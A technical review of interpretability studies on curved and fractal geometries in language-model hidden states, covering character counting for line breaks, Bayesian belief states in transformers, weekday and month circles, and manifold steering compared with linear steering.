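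These experiments show that the model uses the subspaces, but they test the curve's shape less directly. Each patch moves the state directly to an average state on the curve. Studies of manifold steering compare movement along a curve with movement in a straight line between two points on it, but Gurnee and colleagues did not make this comparison between counts. Their evidence for the rotation comes from the heads' weights and activity, and they did not alter the rotation itself.

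Another test used misleading text. In files that list changes to source code, the symbol "@@" can mark a sensible place to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to it. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, these heads attended to it as well as to the previous newline, and this disrupted the newline prediction. They then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few, mostly sequences from code such as ">>" and "}}", disrupted the prediction badly.

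Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the line-break prediction more, as the proposed mechanism predicts. But code symbols could also disrupt it in other ways, such as by making the text look less like prose.

### The search for the curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's hidden states, so *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same structure in models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of the newlines correctly, Pythia-410M 63.8% and Qwen3-8B 62.5%. No version of GPT-2 got above 19.7%, although the largest has more than three times as many parameters as Pythia-410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data explains the difference, but did not test this.

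| Model | Best layer for the probe | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in the first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The stronger models had smooth curves with the counts in order. Llama and Gemma-2 also had sparse features that peaked at different counts across nearly the whole range. Other details of the Claude study did not replicate. The best layer was never among the first two, and the fourth to sixth principal components, where Claude's curve has a complex twist, had less consistent structure.

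A model with a high probe score also didn't always predict line breaks well. The probe on Pythia-160M had an $R^2$ of 0.744, but the model predicted only 36.1% of newlines. The Gemma-3 models predicted at least 63.9% despite the low score in the table.

In Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, the curve makes one turn about every 155 characters. This period may come from PCA rather than the models, because the sample spans 150 characters and PCA on a smoothly changing series often produces waves that fit the sampled range. Repeating the analysis with other line widths would test this. Sinii and Balagansky replicated parts of the geometry but did not test the mechanism, since they did not examine boundary heads or alter any hidden states.

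In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the first three principal components of the character count at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. This increased the average error in line-break position from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect. But removing three directions taken from probes trained to read the count and its position on a helix also had little effect at widths up to 150. The model therefore doesn't necessarily depend on the directions that are good for reading the count.

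Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of added weights to bring the hidden states closer to a perfect helix, without training on line breaks. The mean error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Placing the counts evenly along a straight line reduced the error to 8.4, so most of the gain did not require a curve. When they copied only the three improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error was still 12.9, so the training must have helped mainly through changes outside those coordinates.

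Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) provide better evidence that the comparison mechanism exists in another model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, they report three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compare the current position with a target length, for example when a prompt asks for a ten-word sentence. The vectors for position and target length lie on aligned curves with ringing, as in Claude. In one experiment, the prompt contained random strings of 30 to 50 characters. The researchers replaced the states at the ends of the earlier strings with states from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length.

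The researchers also searched ordinary text for the heads' characteristic output and found it near the ends of DNA sequences, table cells and haiku lines. This suggests that the model uses the heads for many tasks, but the researchers picked these examples by hand and did not test them with interventions.

### From counting to reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues describe line breaking as a form of perception. It is much easier to study than most reasoning because they could label every token with the correct character count, vary the line width, and know the right answer in advance. Few steps in a written argument have a correct value on a known numerical scale. Line breaks are also common in training data, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may develop unusually clear mechanisms for tasks they do well.

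The study shows that curves in hidden states can be part of a multi-step computation, in which later layers use intermediate results such as "8 characters remain". A model could use similar operations when it reasons about quantities. But the finding gives little support to Zhang's idea that reasoning is movement on one semantic manifold, because Claude has separate curves for token length, character count, line width and characters remaining, and it compares points on different curves.

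The heads estimate the character count afresh at each token instead of moving the state for the previous count along a curve. For example, the count is 35 at "also" and 42 at "called", but the model doesn't get to 42 by taking the state for 35 and moving it forward by 7.

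## How hidden states represent uncertainty

In the line-breaking task, every token has one correct character count. But often the text doesn't determine the quantity a model needs, so it is most useful to compute a probability for each possible value. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief, in a purely statistical sense.

### A process with three modes

A hidden Markov process is a simple random text generator. It is always in one of a few modes, which an observer can't see. (Statisticians call these modes hidden states, but they are different from a transformer's hidden states.) At each step, the process randomly stays in its mode or switches to another, then produces a token that depends on the mode.

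*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process called Mess3, which has three modes and produces the letters A, B and C. The process stays in its current mode with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The most likely letter is A in mode 1, B in mode 2 and C in mode 3. Each mode produces its most likely letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

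An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the letters can update a belief with Bayes' rule. Let the row vector $\eta$ hold the probabilities of the modes, and let entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ be the probability that the process moves from mode $i$ to mode $j$ and writes $x$. After the letter $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

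Before any letters, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first letter is A, multiplying by the probabilities of A in each mode gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025), and dividing by the sum gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Before the next letter, the possible change of mode turns the belief into (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). If that letter is B, multiplying by the probabilities of B and dividing by the sum gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Mode 2 is now the most likely, but the earlier A still counts in favour of mode 1. If B comes before A, the first two numbers swap, so the order matters.

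### A pattern fixed in advance

The three probabilities sum to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one mode. Seeing an A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one near the first corner, where mode 1 has a probability of at least 0.374. B and C do the same at the other corners. After one letter, some mode therefore has a probability of at least 0.374, which leaves a hole around the centre. Each possible next letter shrinks this whole pattern, including the hole, into its own smaller triangle, and further letters repeat the process.

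The result is a fractal, with gaps at ever smaller scales. It lies in a plane but isn't a manifold. The probabilities of the process fully determine its shape, so Shai and colleagues could calculate it before examining any network. Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, found the curve for character counts by looking at Claude's hidden states.

### Recovering the pattern

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional hidden states to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences. They recorded the last-layer state $a$ for every possible sequence of up to ten letters, and used linear regression to find a matrix $W$ and a vector $c$ for which $Wa + c$ came closest to the correct belief. The plotted values of $Wa + c$ formed the fractal.

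The fractal pattern was blurred early in training and became sharper as the network's predictions improved. A regression fitted to 20% of the sequences also produced the pattern for the other 80%. Randomly reassigning the beliefs among the sequences made the regression send every state to the centre of the triangle, so a linear map can't produce this fractal from just any set of states.

However, good predictions on Mess3 already imply most of the pattern. If $b_1$ is the probability of mode 1, the probability that the next letter is A is $0.114 + 0.659\,b_1$. The whole belief can therefore be calculated from a network's next-letter probabilities if they are perfect. The last-layer state determines the logarithms of these probabilities, so it must contain some distorted version of the fractal, though a linear map won't necessarily fit it.

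A second process gives stronger evidence. It repeatedly generates two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit still affects the belief about what comes later. The process has five modes and 36 possible beliefs, many with the same next-bit probabilities. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, versus 0.31 for distances between next-bit probabilities, so the network had kept information it didn't need to predict the next token.

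Shai and colleagues had to combine the states from all layers to recover these beliefs. This fits the earlier point that a last-layer state only needs to hold what matters for the next token. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require the linear form that training produced.

### Changing the belief

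The linear map is a probe, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out Bayesian updating. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) changed the states of their trained Mess3 network so that a probe would decode a different belief. They compared the network's new predictions with the ones that belief implies. They tried the same kind of regression as Shai and colleagues, ridge regression (which penalizes large weights), and distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace where changing the states produces the intended predictions.

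| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in predictions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression recovered the triangle almost perfectly, but moving the states along the directions it found barely changed the output. This is because regression divides by the variance in each direction. Suppose the states vary by only 0.0001 along some direction that tracks the belief. The probe can give that direction a weight of 10,000, so moving the state by 0.0001 changes the probe's reading by 1 but is too small a change to affect the predictions. In this network, a single direction with almost no variance held about 92% of the probe's squared weight.

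The other two methods found subspaces that did control the predictions, although their triangles were visibly distorted. So the network uses something close to the belief. But Emneby and colleagues changed the state at the final normalization, just before the unembedding, so their experiment shows how the last step turns a belief into a prediction, but not how the earlier layers compute the belief.

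*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on probes alone. On processes with four modes, a probe read beliefs about as well from an untrained transformer as from a trained one. A probe that saw only the last four tokens did at least as well. An untrained network still passes on information about recent tokens, and the probe can compute the beliefs from that. The improvement Shai and colleagues saw during training partly answers this concern for Mess3.

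### Adding up evidence in parallel

Bayes' rule calculates each belief from the one before, whereas attention gathers information from all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how small transformers deal with this. In a one-layer network trained on a version of Mess3, the attention head starts from the belief before any letters, $\pi$, and adds a separate correction for each letter $z_s$ up to the current position $d$:

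$$\pi + \sum_{s \le d} \big[P(\text{mode at } d \mid z_s) - \pi\big]$$

Older letters count for less, because the mode may have changed since. With the probabilities above, each step back multiplies the correction by 0.85. For the letters A and B, the formula gives (0.514, 0.630, −0.145), which can't be a belief because a probability can't be negative. The correct belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The states after attention form a different fractal from the one for exact beliefs, and Piotrowski and colleagues could predict it from the formula. The feed-forward block then brings the states close to the correct pattern.

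More training may not make the beliefs recovered from hidden states exact. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 networks on Mess3 for 10 million steps, and the error in the recovered beliefs fell smoothly along with the prediction error. In a single run of 100 million steps, the error in the beliefs later rose again and seemed to level off. One explanation is that the network settles on an approximation it can represent instead of the exact beliefs.

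### Several unknowns at once

Ordinary text depends on many unknowns, such as the topic and the speaker. If there are $N$ independent processes with three modes each, a joint belief assigns a probability to every combination of modes, which takes $3^N - 1$ numbers. A separate belief for each process takes only $2N$ numbers in total.

Separate beliefs about each process lose information unless the processes remain independent once the tokens are known. Suppose that two processes with two modes each are either both in mode 1 or both in mode 2, with probability 0.5 each. The belief about each process is then (0.5, 0.5), the same as if all four combinations were equally likely.

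*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers learn one joint belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. The experiment ran five processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3, and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in all, with nothing in the tokens to show that they had parts. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions and separate beliefs in 10. After training, 11 principal components accounted for 95% of the variance in the hidden states, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. The directions for different processes were also nearly perpendicular. The result held for hidden states with up to 480 dimensions, more than enough for a joint belief.

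In a further experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones, so that separate beliefs were no longer enough for the best predictions. The states still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, and at high noise levels they expanded again later. The researchers interpret this as a built-in preference for separate beliefs. Training may also find separate beliefs first because they provide most of the gain in prediction.

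Theory again predicted the numbers before they were measured. Counting principal components also avoids the problem that Emneby and colleagues found, because it ignores directions with almost no variance. But these measurements describe only shape, so they don't establish that the network uses each plane separately.

### Beliefs in pretrained language models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, put long sequences from hidden Markov processes into the prompts of existing models. Without further training, Qwen-3-1.7B's hidden states contained a noisy version of the fractal. In most layers, copying the hidden states' components in the relevant subspace from one sequence's run into another's shifted the predictions as expected.

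However, patching failed in the first three layers on processes that require a long memory, even though a probe could read the beliefs there. This is probably because later layers could still access the unchanged earlier tokens. Patching failed entirely in OLMo-2-1B, although the probe was accurate there too. Dai and colleagues also patched in estimates from several simpler methods, and predictions from the last few symbols were the most effective overall. They conclude that the models approximate the best prediction from a limited window instead of updating a belief step by step.

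Nobody knows the modes behind ordinary text, so there is no pattern to check against. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity formed a triangle or a similar shape, and found 13 candidates. In five, position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. One of these five, which seems to distinguish first, second and third person, also had the highest steering score, 0.419. But a random group of features scored 0.358, so the steering result is weak evidence.

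### Mean and spread in Llama

To study beliefs about continuous quantities, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533,460,689,432". Llama has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities can be compared directly with the true distribution. The two were close after about 100 numbers.

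The researchers then varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and the hidden states formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500 gave a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Probes distinguished the means at every layer, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means did worse on pairs farther along the curve, so no single direction separates the means equally well along the whole curve.

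A theory predicted the fractal, but none predicted these curves. The mean and the spread also separate less neatly than the five processes above. Sarfati and colleagues tried to reconstruct the states for other combinations of mean and spread by adding a shift along one curve to a shift along the other, but the results did not match the real states.

In another experiment, the mean of the numbers in a list jumped from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers. Llama's predicted mean adapted quickly, but its predicted spread first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. Across successive tokens, rather than layers, the hidden states moved from one region to another through states that represent wide distributions.

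Sarfati and colleagues compared Llama with an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one normal distribution. After 300 numbers from the new distribution, that observer would expect a mean of about 392 and a spread of about 196. Llama adapted far faster, so it does not behave like that observer, but an observer who allowed for sudden changes would also adapt quickly. When the distribution switched back and forth several times, Llama's later transitions were faster, which would be expected if it had detected the switching.

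### Steering the mean

To test the curve causally, Sarfati and colleagues moved last-layer states for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. When they moved the states in a straight line, the predicted spread was much too large by the time the predicted mean reached 500. The spread stayed close to 100 when they instead followed a smooth curve fitted through the average states for the means in between.

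The failure of the straight line isn't a consequence of normal distributions as such. As in the example with Paris and Berlin, the halfway point gives probabilities proportional to the geometric means of the original ones, leaving aside the final normalization. For exact normal distributions with means 300 and 700 and a spread of 100, the probability of the number $n$ is then proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(n-300)^2 + (n-700)^2}{4 \cdot 100^2}\right) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(n-500)^2}{2 \cdot 100^2}\right)$$

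which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the correct spread. Normalization would tend to narrow it further. The extra width therefore probably comes from differences between Llama's predictions and exact normal distributions, such as too much probability on numbers far from the mean.

The curved path was also almost certain to give the right output. It passes near the average state for a mean of 500, and Llama produces similar states when it predicts that mean. Because the change is made at the last layer, only the normalization and the unembedding remain. The straight-line method, by contrast, used only the two endpoints. The comparison shows that a straight line can have side effects, but it doesn't show that earlier layers move states along the curve. Steering with interpolated probe directions, a separate method, kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500.

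### Whether this is reasoning

Updating a belief is statistical inference because it uses evidence to draw a conclusion about something unseen. The experiment with random bits also shows that a network can retain a conclusion that will matter only later, as any multi-step argument requires.

A phone also combines uncertain evidence when it estimates its position from noisy satellite signals, but few people would call that reasoning. The rule for using the evidence is the same at every step, and there is no need to choose between lines of argument or to notice and correct a mistake. The ideal solution updates beliefs repeatedly with Bayes' rule, but the network may not. Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention added up evidence in parallel, and Dai and colleagues found that a limited window of recent symbols best explained the predictions. A network can therefore produce a state at the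 right point in the belief triangle without first computing the earlier beliefs.

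## Steering along the circle of weekdays

Answering a question such as "What day is three days after Friday?" requires a short calculation with a single correct answer, which is closer than belief updating to what people usually mean by reasoning. Such questions have also become a standard test case for curved arrangements of hidden states, because the days of the week have a cyclic order that is easy to check.

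### The first circles

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions and plotted the part of the hidden state that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the weekdays lie in order around a circle in one group's plot, and the months do the same in another's.

Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about weekdays and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would achieve, so a model can have the circles without being able to answer the questions.

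To test whether the circle affects the model's answers, Engels and colleagues trained a probe that maps the state at the weekday's token to a point on a circle. They moved that point to a different day and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole state from another prompt. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the point's angle determined which day the model used.

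Later layers therefore use the plane of the circle to identify the day mentioned in the question. It is less clear how the model then adds three days. Rotating the point by three sevenths of a turn would work, and small networks trained only on modular arithmetic use circles in their calculations.

### Circles from word counts

The circle may come from word statistics, a simpler origin than arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how many months separate them. They proved that this symmetry produces circles in word embeddings, which are vectors learned purely from how often pairs of words occur together.

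The argument also works for weekdays. Let $C(d)$ measure how much more often than chance two days with a gap of $d$ days occur together. The embedding then gives day $i$ the coordinates $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\cos(2\pi k i/7)$ and $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\sin(2\pi k i/7)$ for $k = 1, 2, 3$, up to a common factor, where

$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{6} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{7}$$

Suppose that $C$ is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3 days, and that gaps of 4, 5 and 6 count as 3, 2 and 1 in the other direction. Then $\lambda_1 = 1.29$, $\lambda_2 = 0.48$ and $\lambda_3 = 0.36$. The first pair of coordinates, which goes round once a week, accounts for 61% of the variance, so PCA shows a circle. The other two pairs go round two and three times a week and bend the loop out of the plane.

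The shape remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the season. If "snow" often appears near both January and February, for example, the two months get similar vectors even if they never appear together. The predicted shapes also matched the hidden states of large language models, although the proof covers only word embeddings. Word embeddings don't calculate anything, so finding a circle is not evidence that a model calculates with it.

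Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, address a related question, which is when distances along such a curve match distances between concepts. Suppose that each value $z$ of a concept has a vector $\phi(z)$ of length 1, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between them. Then

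$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

Every path along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the corresponding path in the concept.

For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, estimated distances along the curve correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. In GPT-2, the years 1900 to 1999 fit a logarithmic scale counted back from 2019, the year of the model's release, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after an even scale did not fit, so it needs a test on other data. Their theory also implies that a concept with only seven values has seven separate points, with nothing in between.

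### A curve for states and a curve for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues nevertheless drew a continuous curve through the seven points and steered the model along it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and recorded the state at the last token after layer 28 of 32. They reduced these states to 64 principal components and averaged them by answer, so one average covers, for example, all the questions whose answer is Wednesday. They then joined the averages in order with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces.

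They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. To measure how far apart two outputs $p$ and $q$ are, they compared the square roots of the probabilities, which gives the Hellinger distance:

$$H = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The outputs for weekdays also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours. The researchers then checked how well distances between states predict distances along the output curve.

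| Task | Correlation for distances along the state curve | Correlation for straight-line distances between states |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations of 0.999 are weaker evidence about shape than they seem. If two curves pass through the same values in the same order with roughly even spacing, distance along each curve is roughly proportional to the number of steps, so the two sets of distances correlate almost perfectly however the curves bend. With 91 ages, the expected correlation would be about 0.99 even if the step lengths on each curve varied independently by 30%. The researchers supplied the order for letters and ages.

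The straight-line baseline is also at a disadvantage because it compares straight-line distances between states with distances along the output curve. Two output distributions that barely overlap have a straight-line Hellinger distance close to 1, whether the ages are 5 or 50 years apart. A fairer baseline would use straight-line distances in both spaces.

### Steering in both directions

On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 51.4° apart, so Monday and Thursday are 154.3° apart. The straight line between them passes within $\cos(77.1^\circ) \approx 0.22$ of the centre. At that point it is at least 0.81 from every day, and no day is much closer than the others. The path around the circle goes through Tuesday and Wednesday and is never more than 0.45 from the nearest day.

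The outputs roughly matched this picture. Manifold steering moved the probability from each day to the next, while linear steering made it jump between non-neighbouring days and sometimes made an unrelated token more likely than any day.

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along each steering path. At each point they calculated $-\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$, where $p$ is the output and $q$ is the nearest point on the output curve, and added up the results. A total of zero would mean every output was on the curve.

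They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing 20 outputs along the output curve and searching for a path of hidden states that would produce them. The search started from a straight line and used 32 of the 64 principal components. They then measured how closely the path followed the state curve.

| Task | Departure from output curve, manifold steering | Departure from output curve, linear steering | $R^2$ with state curve, path found by search | $R^2$ with state curve, straight line |
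|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Manifold steering was better by a factor of about 2.8 on average, but for weekdays the absolute difference was small. An even split between Monday and Thursday is about 0.35 from the output curve, so three such outputs out of 50 would account for linear steering's whole departure from the curve. An even split counts as unnatural only because these questions have a single answer, and it would be sensible for a meeting equally likely to be on either day.

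The reverse search is the better evidence because it used no information about the state curve and still moved towards it. But the match is far from exact, particularly for ages.

### A grid of words and a car on a hill

In another experiment, the researchers assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words over the grid. The model learned from the prompt which words were neighbours. Its states formed a curved sheet, and steering along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted column but not the row. Linear steering instead jumped between the endpoints. Word counts from training can't explain this arrangement, because the words were neighbours only in the prompt.

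The video experiment used a small recurrent network trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. Steering along the curve representing the car's position moved the car smoothly up the hill, while linear steering produced blurred or ambiguous frames.

Distances along the state and output curves had a correlation of 0.99 here, versus 0.06 for straight lines. But the researchers calculated the output probabilities for each position from the distance between the network's state and points on the state curve, instead of using the network's own output. The two curves were therefore bound to be related, so the frames are more informative than this correlation.

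### Two differences besides the shape

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the problem of steering changes "from finding the right direction to finding the right geometry", but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of geometry. Manifold steering changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's state. Linear steering replaced the whole state with a blend of two averages, which erased any other information about the prompt. Some of the unnatural outputs could come from this loss. Linear steering within the same 64 components would have been a better control.

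The curve also uses the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight line uses only those for Monday and Thursday. (The same was true when Sarfati and colleagues steered the mean of an inferred distribution.) A path of three straight segments, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, would use the same averages as the curve without being smooth. On the unit circle, it would stay at least 0.90 from the centre. If this path steered as well as the curve, the benefit would come from passing near states the model normally reaches, and the curve's shape between them would be unimportant.

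A model's states can also lie on a curve while the model relies on a straight direction through them, as Qwen does when it compares numbers. Fitting a curve requires a concept whose values have a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the method extends to refusals or flattery, which are more important to control than weekdays.

### Comparing several possible shapes

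A partial remedy is to test several shapes instead of assuming one. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from the distances $d_{ij}$ that a proposed shape would give. For a circle of dates, $d_{ij} = 2\sin(\pi\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the shorter gap between the dates as a fraction of a year. The method then looks for a linear map $W$ that reproduces these distances from the hidden states $x_i$, by minimizing

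$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i - x_j)\|^2 - d_{ij}^2\right)^2$$

The score is the remaining mismatch on states that the method did not use to find $W$. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes, including lines, circles and separate clusters, in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. When the prompt listed the same dates but asked who was born in a particular season, the states at the end of the prompt formed clusters, so the shape depends on the question as well as the concept.

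The scores for the different shapes were often close. The researchers repeated the comparison on 500 random resamples to separate them, but this shows only that a small difference is consistent. They also added noise to the subspace they had found at the first layer. This reduced accuracy even when the subspace had only two dimensions, whereas noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the subspace carries information the model needs, but not that the information is arranged in a circle, because noise would destroy it in any arrangement.

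The method also can't find a shape that nobody proposed, a limit that sparse autoencoders don't share. Ideally, a few of their features would be active together everywhere on a curve and reconstruct all of it, and three are enough for a circle around the origin. In practice, they break curves into short, partly redundant pieces, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They suggest that dilution is why steering with a single feature is often unreliable, since the feature pushes the state in one fixed direction while the curve bends away.

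To reassemble curves from their features, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by whether they tend to be active at the same time or to exclude each other. This recovered known curves without labels and found some new ones. Grouping features by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss a curve whose features point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues also admit that the word "manifold" is partly convention and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real hidden states meet the strict definition.

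### Between the days

Steering at layer 28 leaves only four layers before the output, so a smooth change in the state can almost directly produce a smooth change in the probabilities. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tried the same kind of steering at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. They changed the state at the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the end of the sentence.

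The output now changed in steps, hardly moving while the state was near a day and then changing quickly on the way to the next. The same happened with the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a tiny change in the layer-2 state affects layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and stayed low when the state moved from a day toward or away from the centre, so a map of sensitivity looks like seven spokes.

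Low sensitivity is only indirect evidence that the model normally reaches a state, so Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that the gaps between days might represent. Time of day was a candidate because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the state towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found this shift too, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

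In a further test, steering the state halfway to the next day on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same amount in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not as positions between weekdays on the circle.

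Uncertainty, the other candidate for placing the state between two days, moved it towards the centre of the circle instead. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the state stayed close to one day's spoke and moved inwards as the wording became more balanced. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen a compatible pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, where uncertainty also moved the state off the circle rather than around it. The states for questions that added more days, and so left the model less certain, formed a stack of separate circles.

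In ordinary web text, the states for each weekday were widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues then substituted each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven resulting states, which removes what the context adds equally to every day. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters, as Modell and colleagues would predict for a concept with seven values. Colours and temperatures vary continuously, so their curves may not have gaps like those between the weekday clusters.

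### Adding six months to August

Even if the states between the days mean nothing, a model could still use the circle to calculate, by rotating one day directly to another. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Wurgaft and colleagues steered, and found that it adds numbers instead. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

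They used distributed alignment search to locate the starting month, the number to add and the answer at the last token. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, they could swap either input with more than 95% success. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer almost perfectly. So this block combines the inputs, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at this token with their probes until layers 22 to 25.

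Patching between tasks showed that the intermediate state holds more than a position on a circle of twelve months. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. In the other direction, a state from "six months after August" made the model answer an addition prompt with 14, or sometimes 114. Patches from months to addition gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Sums of 9 and 21 share a position on the circle, since both lead to September, but they produced different numbers after patching.

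Llama uses circles for the addition, but with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. A sum $n$ has the angle $360^\circ \times n/T$ on a circle of period $T$, so 14 is at 144° for $T = 10$, at 288° for $T = 5$ and at 0° for $T = 2$. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, that compute these angles for weekdays, months, hours and plain addition. Probes trained only on addition could steer the answers to calendar questions, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger, so other parts of the state probably carry the sum too.

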